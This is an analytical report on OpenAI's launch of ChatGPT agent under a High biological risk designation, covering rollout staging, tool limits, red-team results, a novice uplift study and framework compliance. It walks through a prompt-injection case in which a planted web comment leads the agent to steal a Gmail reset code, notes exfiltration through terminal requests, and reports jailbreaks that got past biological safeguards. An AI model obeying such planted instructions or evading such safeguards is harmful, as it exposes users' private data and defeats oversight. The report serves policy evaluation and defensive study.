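Charging for access does serve the framework's aims a little. A subscription leaves a billing record, which could help OpenAI trace a user or recognize someone it has banned. AI Lab Watch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, doubted that bans would work because people could use several accounts, but each new account with the agent would have cost at least $20 a month. That might deter someone who is merely curious. It would hardly stop the resourceful, persistent novice who most worried OpenAI's outside experts, and OpenAI did not claim that it would.

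### Could the staging have helped anyway?

A gradual rollout can make a product safer even if the company chose it for other reasons. The framework suggests testing a gradual release by watching each group of users for abuse. A few days with only Pro users might have shown OpenAI that a jailbreak was circulating on social media, or that its filters were sending far too many accounts to human reviewers. OpenAI could then have fixed either problem before millions more people had access.

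However, a few days would not have revealed much about the attackers OpenAI feared most. It expected them to need weeks or months, and Plus users started less than a week after Pro users. An early group may also contain no attackers. As a hypothetical example, if one user in a million were a serious attacker, a first group of 100,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including one. For any rare kind of misuse, a first week without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work.

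OpenAI also didn't announce any safety check between the stages of the rollout. It had said it would expand access to Operator only once it was confident the product was safe, but when it launched the agent, it promised Plus and Team users access within days. It missed that target and attributed the delay to demand.

The agent may have been more useful as a trial for GPT-5. For three weeks, OpenAI ran its new biological safeguards on a product that only subscribers could use, most of them for no more than 40 messages a month. It then put the same safeguards on GPT-5, which was open to everyone. OpenAI had already used o3 in a similar way. It never described the agent as a trial, and the two release dates may have depended more on when each product was ready. But OpenAI would have had more to learn from those three weeks than from the few days between the Pro and Plus releases.

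## Were the limits on browsing and tools biological safeguards?

OpenAI tightly limited what ChatGPT agent could do on websites, in its terminal and with a user's data, but mostly to guard against hijacking of the agent, serious mistakes and ordinary misuse rather than biological risk. Operator, which OpenAI had rated Low for biological risk, already had most of these limits. The one clear effect of the High designation on tool use was that the biological monitors checked the agent's requests to its tools as well as its conversation with the user.

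### The reason OpenAI gave for each limit

OpenAI's system card covers prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from users in its part on product risks, which is separate from the part on biological safeguards. In January, OpenAI had divided Operator's risks the same way, by whether they came from a website, the model or the user.

| Limit | How it worked at launch | Risk named in the system card | Already on Operator? |
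|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmations | The agent asked before buying something, sending an email or taking similar actions | Prompt injection; mistakes | Yes |
| Watch Mode | On sensitive sites, such as email or banking, the agent paused if the user stopped watching | Prompt injection; mistakes; harmful requests | Yes |
| Terminal network limits | The terminal could only download images and certain datasets | Prompt injection | Operator had no terminal |
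| Disabled memory | The agent could not use what ChatGPT remembered about the user | Prompt injection | OpenAI described no such limit |
| Blocked websites | The agent could not open certain sites linked to harmful or illegal activity | Harmful requests | Yes |
| Refused tasks | The agent declined bank transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods | Harmful requests | Yes |

OpenAI did not give biology as a reason for any of these limits, and its launch post put the agent's general risks and its biological safeguards under separate headings. OpenAI treated bank transfers as a possible mistake by the agent in the launch post and as a harmful request in the system card. It also had different groups test the agent for different risks. Cybersecurity organizations attacked the agent with prompt injections, while people with biosafety-relevant PhDs tried to extract dangerous biological help.

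How two of the limits work is better evidence than the layout of a document. Confirmations and Watch Mode leave the decision to the user. That helps when a website or the agent is at fault, but in OpenAI's biological threat model the user is the attacker, who would watch the screen and approve the action.

It is therefore odd that OpenAI listed Watch Mode in July as a protection against harmful requests. In May, it had listed Watch Mode for Operator only as a protection against prompt injection and mistakes. OpenAI did not explain the addition. The reason may be that Watch Mode makes fraud or spam harder to run on a large scale, because someone has to watch every task.

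Press coverage sometimes grouped the two sets of measures together. Windows Central described both the biology monitors and the disabled memory as ways to keep the agent from getting out of control, although it correctly reported that OpenAI disabled memory to guard against prompt injection.

### How a web page can hijack an agent

OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT Agent* gives an example of prompt injection. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. While researching restaurants, the agent comes across a comment in which an attacker has planted instructions to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another website. If the agent mistakes these instructions for part of its task, it will steal the code using the access the user gave it to plan dinner.

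OpenAI trained the model to ignore such comments, but it added other limits in case the training failed. The theft can succeed only if the agent can reach private information and send it out. ChatGPT's memory can hold details from earlier conversations that have nothing to do with dinner, perhaps about a user's health or job. Disabling memory prevents a hijacked agent from reading those details there and revealing them. The emails are still exposed because the user connected them for the task.

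The limits on the terminal closed off one way of sending information out. With unrestricted internet access, a short piece of code could upload a file to an attacker's server without anything showing in the browser window. At launch, OpenAI restricted the terminal to GET requests, which fetch data from the web, and allowed these only for images, certain datasets (such as a commonly used official government dataset) and associated information. Even a GET request can carry a little information out in its web address, which may be why OpenAI also restricted the kinds of download and kept its monitors and filters running.

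Confirmations and Watch Mode give the user a chance to notice an attack. If the planted comment told the agent to email the code to someone, the agent should ask before sending it, and the user should already be watching because the agent is using an email account.

OpenAI thought prompt injection could do more damage through ChatGPT agent than through earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once. This explains the stricter limits in July without reference to biology. In October, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", according to Fortune (2025).

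### What OpenAI had already built for Operator

OpenAI had practical reasons for most of these controls six months before the High designation. It ran Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five were harder to undo or potentially severe. For example, Operator sent an email to the wrong person and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

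OpenAI had already given Operator detailed rules by January 2025, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of them. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a passage telling Operator to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, deletion or message, but not before adding something to a shopping cart. The text published as *OpenAI Operator System Prompt* also told Operator to refuse tasks involving gambling, controlled substances or weapons.

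Operator also declined banking transactions and stock trades. The Operator system card illustrates a refusal with a request to order regulated chemicals. Refusing such orders is perhaps the browsing control closest to a safeguard against chemical weapons, and OpenAI had it on Operator, which it rated Low for chemical and biological risk.

The Decoder wrote on 7 January 2025 that worries about prompt injection had reportedly delayed Operator's launch. OpenAI collected 31 attacks that had worked on older versions of the model. Without protections, Operator was susceptible to 62% of them, and the finished model to 23%. OpenAI then added a monitor that paused Operator when it detected a suspicious screen. The monitor caught 76 of the 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300.

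OpenAI kept these controls when it moved Operator to an o3-based model in May. It rated that model below High in biology, partly because the model did worse than o3 on biological tests. Only the limits on the terminal and memory were therefore new in July. Operator had no terminal to restrict. It also ran on its own website, whereas the agent worked inside ChatGPT, which is probably why OpenAI had to decide in July whether an agent should be able to read a user's saved memories.

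OpenAI applied the same usage rules to ChatGPT agent and Operator. It updated its guidance on acceptable use on launch day, and OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) states that the guidelines also cover any continuing use of Operator. If the biological designation had prompted the agent's rules on fraud or regulated goods, OpenAI would have had little reason to apply the same rules to Operator, which did not have that designation.

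Anthropic put similar limits on its own browser agent in 2025. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Chrome safely* advises users to stop a task immediately if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics or opening unexpected websites, because this could be a sign of prompt injection. Anthropic also barred Claude from stock trading. Its later *Using Claude in Chrome safely* repeats the warning and refers users to a guide on permissions. This comparison is less clear-cut than the one with Operator, because Anthropic had activated stronger protections against biological misuse for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But Anthropic's advice about unexpected websites, like OpenAI's limits, is meant to protect the user from hostile pages.

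### Test results against Operator

In July, OpenAI compared the agent with both versions of Operator on several tests of these controls. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
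| Resists theft of data it would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The agent beat both versions of Operator only at ignoring irrelevant instructions. It was worse than the o3 version on everything else, though the gap of 1.1 percentage points in confirmations could easily be due to chance if the July test used about as many tasks as the 607 in January's confirmation test. OpenAI also said that the agent's confirmation score of 91.0% was an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

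The results on data theft are more worrying. When an attack required the agent to find the private data, for example by opening another page, the agent failed 33% of the time, compared with 25% for Operator on o3. It also failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 2% for Operator. OpenAI did not explain why the agent did worse on either measure.

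These figures do not measure the chance that an attack would succeed in practice, because OpenAI built the data-theft tests around difficult cases and tested only the model's own behaviour, without the monitors, Watch Mode or other protections. For more critical actions, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Many of the financial tasks that it should have refused therefore had a second protection. OpenAI also manually tried eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and the agent passed all of them.

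In May, OpenAI had reported confirmation rates of 94% for Operator on o3 and 92% for the older version, both slightly higher than in the July comparison. OpenAI had presumably changed the test or how it graded the answers, so the July figures are useful mainly for comparing the three models with each other.

Most of these scores were lower than those of the latest version of Operator, though they should have improved if the High designation had led OpenAI to tighten every control on the agent. Meanwhile, the agent responded safely to dangerous biological requests more often than o4-mini, the earlier model in the system card's comparison. This is consistent with the biological work and the browsing work being separate projects, but it is only modest evidence, since OpenAI may have tried to improve both and succeeded with one.

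### Where the designation reached the tools

OpenAI included the scanning of external tool calls in its biological monitoring. The agent asks the user for confirmation before sending an email, but if the monitor finds forbidden biological content in a tool call, it can stop the exchange whatever the user wants. This makes sense when the user may be the danger, and it is the main reason to see tool-call scanning as a biological safeguard even though it acts on a browser.

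OpenAI did not define "external". The term clearly covers a request to a website, but it may not cover code that runs entirely inside the agent's own virtual computer. If it doesn't, the monitors would have covered the user's request and the agent's final output, but not every calculation in between.

Biology may also have influenced the tools in ways OpenAI did not spell out. Its biological threat model includes "agent hijacking and tool misuse" among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. An attacker who took over other people's agents could spread dangerous questions across strangers' accounts, which would make bans much less effective. Defences against prompt injection could therefore support the biological safeguards, although OpenAI did not classify them as such.

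The other hint comes from the red teaming by biosafety experts. OpenAI responded to some of their most serious findings with "moderation or product changes" before launch, but it did not identify the changes. One of them may have been a minor restriction on the terminal or browser. Confirmations, Watch Mode and the blocked websites probably did not originate with these changes, because Operator already had all three.

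### How the limits could still hinder biological misuse

A limit that OpenAI adopted against prompt injection can also hinder someone seeking a biological weapon. The limit on the terminal is the most plausible example. In January, OpenAI tested Operator on tasks involving biological design software and suppliers' websites. Operator succeeded only 1% of the time, partly because it saw everything as screenshots and often misread long DNA sequences. A terminal handles text directly, so adding one probably made the agent more useful for biology. Restricting the terminal may have reduced that benefit.

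The limits at launch may explain why SecureBio failed to get the agent to install a biological design tool. Installing software usually requires downloading packages from the internet, which the limits would apparently have prevented. But OpenAI did not give the cause of the failure, and it is unclear whether SecureBio's version of the agent had the same network limits as the public one. SecureBio had also seen similar tool failures with o3, so the July restrictions may not have been the cause.

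Even if the terminal limits did block such software, a determined user could install it on an ordinary computer and ask the agent how to use it. The biological safeguards would then have to stop the agent from giving dangerous advice. The limits would matter most for novices who needed the agent to do the technical work. The High threshold concerns such novices, but OpenAI did not defend the limits on these grounds.

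Disabling memory could also have a small effect, because OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months, and an agent that remembered earlier sessions would make a long project easier. But the attacker could keep notes and paste them into the next conversation. The blocked websites are harder to assess because OpenAI did not publish a list. It described them as sites associated with activities its usage policies prohibit, and on the help page for *ChatGPT Agent* it gave "security, safety, and compliance" as the reasons for blocking them. Some of the sites could be relevant to weapons, but Operator had already blocked websites under the same policies.

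OpenAI's choice of what to restrict also suggests that the limits were not aimed at biology. SecureBio had found that the agent's advantage over o3 came from finding and combining scattered sources. Restricting access to scientific literature would have been the obvious way to reduce that advantage by limiting tools. OpenAI left web research open and relied on its monitors to catch dangerous content. It restricted the terminal's downloads by type of request and file, with no mention of subject, so the limit applied equally to housing statistics and data on viruses.

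### What OpenAI later relaxed

At launch, OpenAI said it might revisit Watch Mode, the terminal limits and the decision to disable memory. Any change to Watch Mode would depend on OpenAI's other protections and on what it learned from people's use of the agent. OpenAI did not make any of these changes conditional on a new biological assessment. In the launch post, it also said it would keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required from users, to make the product more useful while keeping it safe.

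The changes are easier to trace in OpenAI's later products than in the agent itself. The release notes for *ChatGPT Agent* have only two entries, and neither mentions a relaxed limit. Around June 2026, the help page for *ChatGPT Agent* still listed confirmations, Watch Mode and the blocked websites. It described the terminal as a tool for running "supported commands", which suggests that some restriction remained but does not show whether the network rules had changed since launch.

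Memory is less clear. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records that OpenAI disabled memory at launch, but it also lists access to past chats and saved memories among the agent's features. OpenAI may have turned memory back on, or the feature list may describe ChatGPT in general.

OpenAI went further in October 2025 with Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), users could let ChatGPT remember details from the sites they visited. The agent could use these browser memories if the user had enabled them, and could work on sites where the user was already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI later noted that browser memories were separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, so Atlas did not simply reverse the July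 decision to keep memory away from the agent because of prompt injection. But three months after that decision, OpenAI let users give the agent access to another store of personal information.

Other limits became stricter in Atlas. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It still paused on some sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching, and users could choose a logged-out mode that kept it out of their accounts. OpenAI had given the agent more personal data but fewer ways to misuse it, which makes sense if the concern was prompt injection. A biological purpose would not explain why reading someone's browsing history required new safeguards.

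By July 2026, OpenAI was moving away from constant supervision by the user and giving some of that work to AI models. ChatGPT Work, which has since replaced ChatGPT agent, could work on a project for hours and run scheduled tasks while the user was away. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), administrators could configure the agent's network access, and OpenAI's most advanced models reviewed important actions involving connected tools before the agent took them.

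The browser in ChatGPT Work shows how quickly a limit could change. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to public websites that did not require signing in or paying. By late 2026, OpenAI had rewritten the page to allow signing in and tasks such as updating records in accounting software. The agent could keep working after the user closed the computer. Users could allow access to every website, although OpenAI recommended against it. In December, Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reported that dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, could also sign in to supported sites with the user's approval.

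OpenAI kept its biological safeguards as it relaxed these limits. GPT-5 had the agent's biological monitors from August 2025, two months before Atlas. ChatGPT Work launched on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI treated as High in biology, so the Preparedness Framework required safeguards. In November 2026, SecureBio still found trained refusals and separate biological classifiers on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI evidently did not see letting an agent work unwatched inside someone's accounts as a reason to relax its biological filters.

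It is less certain that OpenAI still scans tool calls for biological content in the same way. OpenAI did not describe such scanning in its announcements of Atlas and ChatGPT Work or on its help page for the cloud browser, which focus on privacy, prompt injection and unintended actions. Some form of scanning probably remains, since the later agents can work alone for much longer.

Confirmations have lasted through all these changes. In late 2026, the cloud browser still asked before making a payment or confirming a booking, even on websites the user had told it to trust. OpenAI had introduced confirmations in January 2025 so that Operator would not buy the wrong thing, so their survival on later High models does not show that they had a biological purpose.

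## What had to be shown before launch, and did it delay the launch?

Before OpenAI could release ChatGPT agent under the High designation, its Safety Advisory Group had to find that the biological safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Outside biologists, a research organization and the British government tried to get past the safeguards. OpenAI fixed flaws they found, and the advisory group judged the result sufficient. Nothing public shows that this work delayed the launch. Much of it took place while the product was being developed, though only OpenAI's internal schedule could rule out a delay of days or weeks.

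### Attacks before release

OpenAI published results from three campaigns against the biological safeguards.

| Testers | Effort | Found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 179 submissions | 16 submissions above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds | OpenAI patched each one or judged the content acceptable |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | OpenAI patched all seven |
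| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses | None defeated every layer; OpenAI did not report the repairs |

All 16 specialists had tested OpenAI's biological safeguards before. Each chose a rubric and tried to get the highest score on it. The rubrics awarded points for content that would help someone along one of the routes to a weapon in OpenAI's threat model. A submission could combine several conversations, so the exercise also tested whether someone could assemble dangerous information from answers that each looked harmless. The reasoning monitor is poorly suited to catching this.

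Of the submissions the specialists sent in for review, they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe. OpenAI scored 16 above its thresholds. Even if all 16 came from the 110, that is only about one in seven of the submissions the specialists considered unsafe. Either the specialists were quick to call an answer unsafe or OpenAI's thresholds were high. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI published neither the thresholds nor the rubrics.

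The 16 cases do not give a failure rate either, because people submitted when they thought they had found something, and OpenAI did not report how many attempts failed. It also did not say how many of the 16 it patched and how many it decided to allow. The specialists were attacking early versions of the filters, so some of their findings may not apply to the version released to the public.

UK AISI's seven attacks were more serious, because a universal jailbreak was the failure OpenAI most wanted to prevent. The institute found them over several months of testing that began with o3, and the attacks also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI let the institute read the monitors' reasoning and the internal policy on biological content, gave it versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and switched off account bans during testing (OpenAI). No ordinary attacker would get this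 help, so seven is a poor guide to how many attacks a member of the public would have found. A determined group could still spend longer on the problem than UK AISI did.

OpenAI patched the seven attacks, but when it published the system card, it was still planning to send UK AISI the updated system for further testing. The card therefore does not show that the final version withstood the institute's attacks.

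Better evidence came in September, when OpenAI described its whole collaboration with UK AISI, from May to August. The institute had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and some of the problems were configuration errors that let harmful content pass without triggering the filters. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By around the release of GPT-5 in August, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real user before they finished. That supports OpenAI's decision to combine filters with bans, but the agent had launched in July, possibly with weaker protection.

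Transformer called this the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. UK AISI says such work is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and help developers strengthen their systems. Its role was not to approve the launch.

FAR.AI concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way, but forty hours is a short test when the expected attacker would persist for weeks or months. FAR.AI's next project for OpenAI was testing GPT-5. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before that model's release, and that OpenAI then dealt with the problem. GPT-5 reused the agent's classifier and monitor, so the same bypass might have worked on the agent in July, though FAR.AI did not report trying it.

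The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access to the agent, but OpenAI published no separate results from CAISI's biological testing. After the launch, CAISI found two security flaws, unrelated to biology, that pre-launch testing had apparently missed. Under certain conditions, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

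### What the novice study measured

The red teamers were experts at attacking AI models. OpenAI also wanted to know what the agent would do for a "novice" with bad intentions, so it had a contractor recruit people with STEM backgrounds outside biology. Experienced red teamers without a biosafety background tested the method first.

Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other was about anthrax. They took one quiz with search engines and other resources but no language model, and the other with the agent available. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

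| Topic | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent | Difference | Approximate 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points | −3 to +15 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points | −13 to +11 points |

OpenAI published a margin of error with each average. The ranges in the last column combine those margins, assuming the groups were independent. For abrin, the margins were 4.3 and 7.9 points, and √(4.3² + 7.9²) is about 9, so the true difference is plausibly within 9 points of 5.8.

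OpenAI tested whether the agent helped a lot, which it defined as a Cohen's d above 0.6, rather than whether it helped at all. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Judging by the published margins, 0.6 would have been a gain of roughly 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. The observed effects were about 0.26 and −0.03, respectively.

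The tests gave p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Failing to prove that an effect is large doesn't usually show that it is small, because a very small study can miss a large effect, but these p-values are high enough to be informative. If the agent's true effect on the abrin scores had been exactly 0.6, a result as low as OpenAI's would have occurred only about 5% of the time. For anthrax, it would have occurred about 1% of the time. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence against a large effect on the anthrax quiz and borderline evidence against one on the abrin quiz.

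The study provides much weaker evidence about smaller effects. A true gain of ten points would fit both sets of results. With groups of this size, a real effect of 0.3, half OpenAI's benchmark, would produce a statistically significant improvement in only about three studies out of ten. OpenAI disclosed that it designed the study to detect a large effect. But in arguing that the remaining risk was low, it wrote that novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift", a stronger claim than the study can support.

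A few people could also have gained a great deal without the average showing it. The published margins imply that abrin scores were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it, which would be expected if the agent helped some people greatly and others hardly at all. The anthrax scores don't show this pattern, so the wider spread may instead be due to who took which quiz.

The participants used the agent with its safeguards on, as the public would, so a small gain may mean that the underlying model was of little help to a novice or that the refusals and filters limited its help. Adding a third group with a helpful-only agent could have distinguished between these explanations.

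The time limit may also have mattered. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu, who worked on the agent at OpenAI, said the product was for someone willing to wait 30 minutes for a detailed report. A participant with an hour to answer at least ten questions could run only a couple of tasks that long, one after the other. Quick questions would have taken less time but made less use of the agent's ability to search at length and combine sources, which is where SecureBio had found its advantage over o3. OpenAI called the exercise an imperfect proxy for real conditions that provided "some additional reassurance", and the exercise supports little more than that.

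### Did the testing delay the launch?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an earlier date for the agent or said that biological testing delayed the launch. The best public account of the agent's development is the interview that Chu and two colleagues, Isa Fulford and Edward Sun, gave around the time of the launch. Asked about biological risk, Chu said the team had done "many weeks of red teaming" and was being very cautious. None of the three mentioned a missed date.

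The biological work delayed the launch only if it finished after everything else was ready, however long it took. Ten weeks of work would have caused no delay if it ended two days before engineers finished the rest of the product. But if the work took only two weeks and began when the product was otherwise complete, it would have delayed the launch by two weeks.

Several things suggest that the safety work overlapped with product development. UK AISI's testing continued through the launches of both the agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI had not tied it to either launch. The 16 specialists used a pre-release version of the product with unfinished filters. SecureBio saw the agent's behaviour change during its tests, which suggests that engineers were still working on the product. OpenAI had also been preparing for a High model for months.

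OpenAI also had other things to wait for. The interviewees said the teams behind Operator and deep research had been working together for only a few months. Sun said the hardest part of training the agent was keeping the process stable while huge numbers of virtual computers visited the internet at once, and that training sometimes failed. Fulford called the result the most basic version the two teams could make together (Sequoia Capital). Prompt injection also needed its own red teaming and fixes, which OpenAI would have had to do whatever the biological rating.

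The interview is weak evidence that no delay occurred, because people promoting a new product to a venture capital firm have little reason to mention one. OpenAI's handling of another release that month is more useful, because it shows the company was willing to admit to a delay for safety. On 12 July 2025, five days before the agent came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was postponing its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Altman said the model had been due the following week but that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas.

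But the comparison is limited. Altman had to call off a launch planned for the following week, whereas OpenAI could have moved an internal date for the agent from 3 July to 17 July without telling anyone, if it had never promised a particular day. Waiting for another round of tests was also less valuable for the agent, because OpenAI could patch it after release. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, pointed out that the company could not withdraw the open-weight model once it was out.

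OpenAI's delays in 2026 were also public. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for some weeks after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its cybersecurity capabilities and told the White House of its plans. A long postponement of the agent would probably have become public too. A short one might not have, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep any delay short because AI companies were, by Nolan's account, racing one another to build agents.

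OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent before some parts of its safety plan had begun. It opened applications for a jailbreak bounty on launch day but started the testing on 29 July, 12 days later. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. OpenAI vetted the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so their findings might not become public. A dedicated team would confirm and fix flaws found through the bounty, on social media or in the agent's own traffic, retraining the model if necessary, and would hold regular safety reviews. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI later said that such bounties could be a useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public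 Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The case for launching depended partly on OpenAI keeping its commitments to run the bounty and fix flaws after release.

OpenAI has not published the dates needed to tell whether the High designation delayed the launch: the original launch target, the day the rest of the product was ready, and the days the Safety Advisory Group received and approved the Safeguards Report. Even those dates would not isolate the designation's effect, because OpenAI did biological red teaming on o3 without designating it High and would presumably have tested the agent too. The designation can account only for any extra time beyond that testing.

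A delay of months is unlikely on the available evidence. OpenAI released the agent less than six months after Operator and about five months after deep research, and the teams that built it had only recently merged. A delay of a week or two is entirely possible. The designation more certainly affected the order of work, because OpenAI had to finish its safety case before release.

### Were the framework's conditions met?

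According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the internal Safeguards Report and found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Outsiders can check only some of the basis for that finding.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI disclosed | What it kept private |
|---|---|---|
| A Safeguards Report | A public summary | The full report |
| A finding that the safeguards were sufficient | The group's conclusion | How the group reached it, and any doubts |
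| A measure of each safeguard's effectiveness, with a pass mark | Many test results, and a minimum detection rate for the topical classifier | Any other pass marks |
| Security controls of the High standard | A short general description | Whether it met each requirement |
| Public information about the safeguards | A detailed system card | Details that could help an attacker |

OpenAI's finding that its safeguards were sufficient is hard to judge mainly because the system card doesn't give the thresholds they had to meet. Under OpenAI's framework, the company chooses how to measure each safeguard and sets a threshold it should reach. The system card reports that the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of a difficult set of examples, but not whether the target was 80% or 95%. It also reports that 16 submissions exceeded "internal thresholds", without giving those thresholds. Nobody outside the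 company can therefore tell whether the safeguards passed comfortably, barely passed, or passed because someone decided the results were good enough.

The framework also allows the group to ask independent experts for their opinions on the evidence it receives. Outside experts helped produce the evidence for the agent, but OpenAI did not disclose whether any of them also reviewed the completed case. Reviewing the case is a separate task, because a red teamer can report a flaw without learning how much weight the company gave it.

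OpenAI disclosed least about security. The framework's security requirements for a High model include outside audits and public summaries of key findings, but the system card covers security in two short paragraphs. It mentions access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, limits on what data can leave OpenAI's systems, and teams that look for intruders and insider threats. It does not mention an outside audit or state that the controls met the High standard.

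This part of the safety case matters because someone who stole a helpful-only version of the model and could run it would face none of the other safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account bans. The novices in OpenAI's threat model probably could not steal it, but a state or criminal group might be able to, and could then pass it on. OpenAI may well have had every required control in place, but the public record does not contain enough evidence to show it.

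### Two criticisms of OpenAI's compliance

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, accepted that OpenAI had shown its training and filters to be "moderately robust" but doubted that this was enough. Stein-Perlman thought the weakest assumption in the safety case was that users could not jailbreak the agent repeatedly. The red-team results could not show whether that assumption held, because OpenAI had fixed the flaws testers found, and it was unclear how hard the next one would be to find.

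UK AISI's assessment is the best answer to Stein-Perlman's request for information. The institute counted the attacks it found and described how much harder they had become to develop and how many warnings they set off, although OpenAI published this only in September and in its own words. But FAR.AI completely bypassed GPT-5's real-time safeguards at around the same time, which shows that a skilled team could still succeed. OpenAI's case depended on whether an attacker could keep succeeding for months without losing the account, and neither finding shows this.

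Stein-Perlman's complaint that OpenAI never explicitly claimed to meet the High security standard is harder to answer. A plain statement that the controls met the standard would have given an attacker almost no help, so OpenAI could not justify omitting it by arguing that detailed descriptions help attackers and that its framework allows it to publish summaries. Those arguments justify withholding only details, such as those of a firewall. The criticism of OpenAI's disclosure therefore stands, though it is not evidence that the controls were missing. Stein-Perlman also judged OpenAI's work on the agent to be about as good as that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than that of every other AI company. Teran was more positive, and recommended that other developers copy the detailed system card and the outside red teaming.

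Coggins and colleagues object to the policy itself, which in their view guarantees no particular mitigation. It lets the chief executive overrule the advisory group and does not guarantee evaluators the resources or time they need. These terms make a long delay less likely, whatever the tests find. They recommend guaranteeing the group more resources, independence and time, and making decisions less unilaterally.

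The strongest reply is that they analysed a document, not a launch. They list this as a limitation, noting that they did not systematically examine how the framework interacts with its surroundings, such as regulation. In July 2025 OpenAI did much of what its policy described, even though nobody could enforce it. It followed the group's recommendation to treat the agent as High, wrote a Safeguards Report, paid for outside attacks on the agent, and published results, some of them unflattering. No rule required it to invite a government institute to test the agent, or to tell the public that the institute had found seven universal jailbreaks.

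That reply would be more persuasive if OpenAI had visibly given something up to keep the promise. A voluntary policy is seriously tested when following it means holding back a finished product while competitors release theirs. If the agent's safeguards were ready when the product was, the July launch was not such a test, and OpenAI's compliance is little evidence of what it would have done otherwise. The postponed open-weight model and the slower release of Astra are better evidence that the company will accept a delay for safety. They do not answer the point about guarantees, because in both cases OpenAI was still free to decide whether to wait.
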